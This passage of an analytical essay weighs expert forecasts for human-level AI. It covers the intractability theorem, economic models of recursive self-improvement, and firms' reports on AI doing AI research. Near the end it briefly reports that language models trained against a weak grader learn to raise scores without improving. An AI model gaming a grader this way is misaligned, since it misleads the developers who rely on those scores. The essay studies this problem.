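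Patel challenges their view, arguing that a system that worked like a good employee would spread very quickly, because it could read a company's files in minutes and a manager could copy it as soon as it proved useful. On this view, slow adoption is mostly evidence that the systems aren't good enough yet. Claude Code's rapid growth shows how fast companies can adopt a product that works. But programmers are unusually willing to try new software, and they can install it without the regulatory approval that hospitals may need.

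Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a single model can confirm or disprove their thesis. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they found it strange that many people took an interest in their essay after being disappointed by GPT-5. By the same reasoning, Astra's success doesn't refute the thesis. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and that superintelligent AI would change society far more than an ordinary invention. If AI systems could build the products, write the safety case and train the staff, the slow stages would go faster. It would be good evidence about which side is right to see how long a profession takes to hand whole jobs to AI after the first reliable system appears.

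### The claim that learning is intractable

The most radical argument is that machine learning can't produce human-level AI in any practical amount of time. Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, and several colleagues published a proof of this claim in their 2024 paper, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They call it the Ingenia Theorem, after an imaginary engineer who has ideal data and any learning method she likes.

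The engineer receives examples, each of which pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. She must find a program of limited length that satisfies this condition:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

- s is a situation, and n is the size of its description.
- A(s) is what the program does in that situation.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of humanlike ones in situation s.
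- |B_s|/|B| is the chance of choosing a humanlike behaviour at random.
- ε(n) is a small advantage over chance. It may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

This is a very low standard. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are humanlike, random choice succeeds 1% of the time, and the program only has to do slightly better than that. The engineer's method only needs a non-negligible chance of finding such a program. The theorem therefore applies even if the goal is only a rough imitation of a person.

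The theorem states that this learning problem is intractable, meaning that the time any general method needs to solve it grows explosively as situations become more complex. Van Rooij and colleagues prove this by connecting it to another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which involves deciding whether some short program fits a set of data perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than chance. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable under standard assumptions. If the engineer had a fast method for the learning problem, she could run it on the same data and check whether the resulting program beat chance. That would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is almost certainly impossible.

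The weak point of the proof is that it allows the examples to come from any distribution, as Guerzhoy (2024) shows in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. A method must therefore work even on data designed to hide its pattern as well as possible. Human behaviour is far more regular. People prefer simple explanations, repeat themselves, copy one another and learn from limited experience, and a learning method can exploit all of this.

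The proof doesn't rely on anything specific to people. If the examples were photographs labelled "cat" or "not cat", the same reasoning would imply that recognising cats is intractable, yet neural networks do it easily because real photographs have structure. Language models also predict human writing far better than chance. A defender of the proof could reply that predicting text is only a small part of human behaviour, and that success with situations of one size doesn't show what happens with larger ones.

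To repair the proof, somebody would have to describe the structure of human behaviour mathematically and show that learning remains intractable despite that structure. Guerzhoy argues that this would be difficult because nobody has precisely defined "humanlike", and because the proof would have to account for each learning system favouring some patterns over others. As it stands, the theorem gives no good reason to expect that human-level AI will take a long time or never arrive.

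### Late capability or late use?

| Who | Latest date given | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Years away, and not next year (2026) | Human-level AI |
| Chollet | About five years (August 2025) | AGI |
| Marcus | None in his September 2026 post | AGI |
| Karpathy | About a decade (October 2025) | AGI |
| Patel | Five to ten years (December 2025) | Human-level learning on the job |
| Erdil | About 20 years (April 2025) | Full automation of remote work |
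| Narayanan and Kapoor | Decades (2025) | Large effects on the economy and society |
| Van Rooij and colleagues | Not in any practical amount of time (2024) | Humanlike AI through learning from data |

Of the experts discussed here, only Erdil and Besiroglu think AGI itself is probably about two decades away or more. When Narayanan and Kapoor predict decades, they mostly mean the time it will take to put AI to use. LeCun, Chollet, Karpathy and Patel each name a problem that could delay AGI by years. It might take decades if that problem proves unusually hard to solve, but they don't predict that.

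Several of these critics have been wrong about what language models could learn. LeCun's table example failed within about a year, and his formula for errors underestimated how well models can correct themselves. Marcus wrote that deep learning was "hitting a wall" in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, although the unreliability he described then remains. Chollet, by contrast, said beforehand what result would count as progress, and Astra produced it.

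The arguments from continual learning and physical work haven't failed any comparable test. Marcus's bet with Brundage ends in December 2027. Patel gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts, as well as a competent manager could in a week.

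## Could AI that does AI research shorten the wait?

Human researchers might need decades to give AI the abilities it still lacks, but AI companies now use their own models to do part of their research. If better models can do more of that work, the next models will arrive sooner, and the missing abilities may too.

Researchers call this feedback recursive self-improvement, though they disagree about what counts. METR (2026) points out that some use the term for any help that AI gives to AI development, while others reserve it for growth that keeps accelerating or for AI development without people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses it for a system that can design and develop its own successor entirely on its own. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has reached this point and that it isn't inevitable.

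### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Economists model the loop using software efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much compute to reach the same level of ability. The compute needed to train a model to the prediction loss of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of about 700 in seven years, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

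More research raises efficiency, but researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) cites evidence from many industries that research effort has grown while each unit of it has achieved less. A simple formula covers both effects:

A = c × H^r

- A is software efficiency.
- H is all the research effort that has gone into it so far.
- c is a constant.
- r is the number of times efficiency doubles when total effort doubles.

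If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, each doubling of efficiency lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers. But the next doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last, so it takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long.

If r is 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much effort as the one before, so twice as many researchers take 35% longer to finish it. If r is 1.2, each doubling needs 1.78 times as much effort, so twice as many researchers finish it in 11% less time. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

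| Doubling of efficiency | Time if r = 0.7 | Time if r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 16.2 months | 10.7 months |
| Third | 21.7 months | 9.5 months |
| All three | 49.9 months | 32.2 months |

The gap starts small, but the tenth doubling takes over 14 years if r is 0.7 and about four months if r is 1.2. In the second case, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within about nine years, which economists call an intelligence explosion. Real software would reach some limit first, because every program needs some computation to do useful work.

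Nobody knows whether r is above or below 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency, the companies' staff and their computing power for experiments have each roughly tripled every year, which makes r about 1. Other published estimates of efficiency growth range from 2.5-fold a year for pre-training at the largest scale to tenfold for the whole development process. With the same growth in effort, those figures would make r about 0.8 and 2.1.

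Even if r is below 1, progress could be very fast for a while. When AI first takes over all the research, a company might suddenly have many times more researchers than it could hire. If that cut the first doubling in the table from 12 months to two, all three doublings would take just over eight months with r at 0.7, although each would be slower than the last. The blog post *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* describes a more detailed calculation with the same r, in which the first year after full automation brings 3.5 years of progress. That result depends on one forecaster's guesses about the other quantities.

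### When researchers have to wait for chips

AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. A simple way to include this is:

R = W^(1 − s) × X^s

R is research effort, W is the number of AI researchers, and X is the computing power available for experiments. The exponent s measures how much the work depends on experiments. If X stays fixed, doubling the number of researchers multiplies effort by only 2^(1 − s), and the loop speeds up only if r × (1 − s) is greater than 1.

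With r at 1.2, the loop accelerates only if s is below one sixth. If s is one half, each doubling of efficiency takes 26% longer than the one before, so a loop that would otherwise accelerate slows down. Companies that spend efficiently should spend a share of about s on experiments, and the real share is probably well above one sixth. Epoch AI estimates that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into experiments and other work outside the final training runs. OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other obstacles shrink.

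The formula may exaggerate the problem, because better software also means that many experiments need less computing power. If each doubling of efficiency let researchers run twice as many useful experiments on the same chips, the shortage would disappear. Better researchers might also choose experiments that teach them more. But the formula may instead understate the problem, because it is based on the assumption that extra researchers can make up for missing experiments to some degree. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to measure how easily one can replace the other, but their results were inconclusive.

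Some new methods work well only in very large models. AI could discover such a method before its developer had enough chips to use it.

Assuming a fixed supply of chips is only a way to test whether AI could sustain the acceleration by itself. The world's AI computing capacity has actually been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and better models bring in revenue that pays for more capacity. If investors lose patience, capacity will grow more slowly, which is closer to the fixed-supply case.

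### What the firms report

Anthropic grades AI's role in its research on a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic applied the scale to Slack messages and other internal records. Anthropic found that Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, but hadn't reached AL5 in any area.

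Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* calls this the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up development of future models. But the index measures who does the work, not how fast the research advances. Claude could do a quarter of the tasks without bringing the next model any closer if those tasks weren't the ones holding it up. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic also acknowledges that the industry has no standard method and that having AI evaluate AI's work is risky.

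OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Fortune (2026), the company's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher that could also set its own research questions by March 2028.

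By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work. The typical researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay. These figures measure activity, and an agent that spends all night on a mistaken approach increases both. Each researcher was also running more experiments, but OpenAI had many more chips than a year earlier, so the increase can't all be attributed to AI.

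OpenAI's figures on success are more informative. The company used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed researchers' tasks, excluding uncertain cases. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue, work that an automated researcher would have to take over.

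Google has disclosed much less. According to Business Standard, Koray Kavukcuoglu claimed in November that self-improvement drove Gemini's recent gains, and said people would continue to oversee the process. He published no measurements to support the claim. It may be true, but outsiders can't separate the effect of AI's help from that of more chips, more staff or better ideas.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that would be harder to misread. One is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computing, rather than to people. That share should rise if AI is replacing researchers, but it would also rise if companies bought more chips for experiments.

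### How much faster is the research?

When one part of a job speeds up, the other parts take a larger share of the time. If programming takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast. Even if programming took no time at all, the project would go only twice as fast. Engineers call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has run into the limit it describes. As Claude produced more code, people couldn't review it fast enough, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

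Estimates of the overall effect at Anthropic vary widely. The highest is 4, the average answer its employees gave in the April survey. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that AI helps as much as making every employee work about 1.55 times as fast, though with little confidence in the exact number. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024, and from this Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion, which assumes that a line of the new code is worth as much as a line of the old.

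Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). This estimate matters more for a forecast than the employees' answers because it covers the pace of research as a whole. It is also more consistent with Redwood's estimate than with the survey's.

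METR's trials show why employees' own estimates need caution. In early 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer with AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR's newest trial found a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thinks is an underestimate. In a METR survey published in May 2026, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The trials suggest that AI now helps programmers rather than slowing them down, but they covered ordinary software projects, which don't involve choosing research questions.

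In a more direct test, published in July 2026 as *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, but they fit OpenAI's experience that agents are better at carrying out research than at planning it.

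AI's judgment also appears to be improving. Anthropic compared its models' choices of the next step in existing research projects with those of human researchers. Its 2025 models made the better choice half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Choosing a next step is easier than finding a project worth doing, so the result doesn't show that Claude could run a research programme.

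### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues used such estimates to devise a test of whether the loop could sustain itself. They measured ability on Epoch's Capabilities Index, where Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Gaining one point requires about 15% more software efficiency. If r is 1, that efficiency gain requires about 15% more research effort. A model that is one point better must therefore add at least 15% to its developer's research effort, or progress will slow once the supply of staff and chips stops growing.

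To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when AI's effect on programmers' speed was roughly zero. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI now makes research four times as productive, as Anthropic's employees estimated, each point has raised productivity by about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably much too high, so they conclude that the feedback is still too weak.

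Redwood's lower estimate of 1.55 strengthens the case, since it implies less than 3% per point. But the result also depends on r. If efficiency grows tenfold a year and r is 2.1, a model needs to add only about 7% per point, and the employees' fourfold gain would be enough. One would have to accept the most optimistic figures for both efficiency growth and r to conclude that the loop is already running away.

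The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the effect seems to be growing. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Whitfill and Cunningham wrote in their note for METR that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *When AI Builds AI*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, similarly warned that an intelligence explosion might be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

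### Will machine learning follow mathematics?

Paul Christiano, who helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI, thinks the surge of mathematical results in the autumn of 2026 could be a preview of what will happen in machine learning. In a Hinton Lecture in Toronto in November, he said AI had produced more mathematical advances in October than were made in the previous decade, and he asked what would happen if the same thing occurred in machine learning, BetaKit reported. He saw no evidence that progress would slow within four years and thought it reasonably likely to continue for another ten. He said that within four years there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best people at everything.

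Machine learning resembles mathematics in some ways, and companies are investing far more in automating it. The main difference is that a computer can check a formal proof without any new experiment, while testing a new training method in a large model can use thousands of chips for weeks. Christiano acknowledges that machine learning is messier and depends more on compute. He is on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but his lecture mainly warned about the dangers of rapid progress and did little to promote the company.

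Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects large changes from AI. But in *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that AI that does AI research will bring progress closer to linear than exponential, because adding agents and compute also adds repetition and waste. Thousands of agents trained on the same data may well propose the same experiment.

According to *Что будет после AGI*, Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind also says that self-improvement can stop, or even make the next system worse, if AI systems misjudge the results of their own research. Language models that train against a weak grader already learn to score higher without getting better. A company that let AI choose its training methods could have the same problem on a larger scale, and might not notice until it tested the finished model on real work.

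### What a forecast of decades has to assume

AI could shorten a long forecast without causing an intelligence explosion. Suppose researchers working at today's pace would reach human-level AI in thirty years, in October 2056. If AI doubles the pace from October 2028, the remaining 28 years of work take 14, and the date becomes October 2042. If AI makes research only one and a half times as fast, the date is mid-2047, just over twenty years away.

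Those dates are based on AI speeding up all the work equally. Some of it may have to happen in real time, such as watching robots in real homes or finding out whether an agent gets better at a job over a year. If such work took up half of the remaining 28 years, doubling the speed of the rest would move the date only to 2049.

So unless people deliberately stop the research, a forecast of decades can be right only if one of two things is true. The first is that the loop stays weak, because experiments need too many chips, improvements become too hard to find or agents still need human judgment. The evidence up to autumn 2026 is consistent with this. But if OpenAI had a capable automated researcher by March 2028, as it intends, and research still didn't speed up much, the explanation would have to be a shortage of something other than researchers.

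AI could instead speed up research without producing the missing abilities, which Cunningham and colleagues call a narrow acceleration. AI might become extremely good at making training code faster and raising scores that a program can check, which would make it still better at those tasks. But it might learn little about retaining skills from a job or handling fragile objects. They think this is more likely in the near term than an acceleration in every kind of ability.

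Progress in one narrow area could still help in others. One of their own examples is a system that, while trying to improve its benchmark scores, discovers a way for models to learn efficiently and update their weights during use. That would be a large step toward continual learning, but it would help less with cheap, dexterous robots, since somebody would still have to design the hands, build the factories and test the machines around people.
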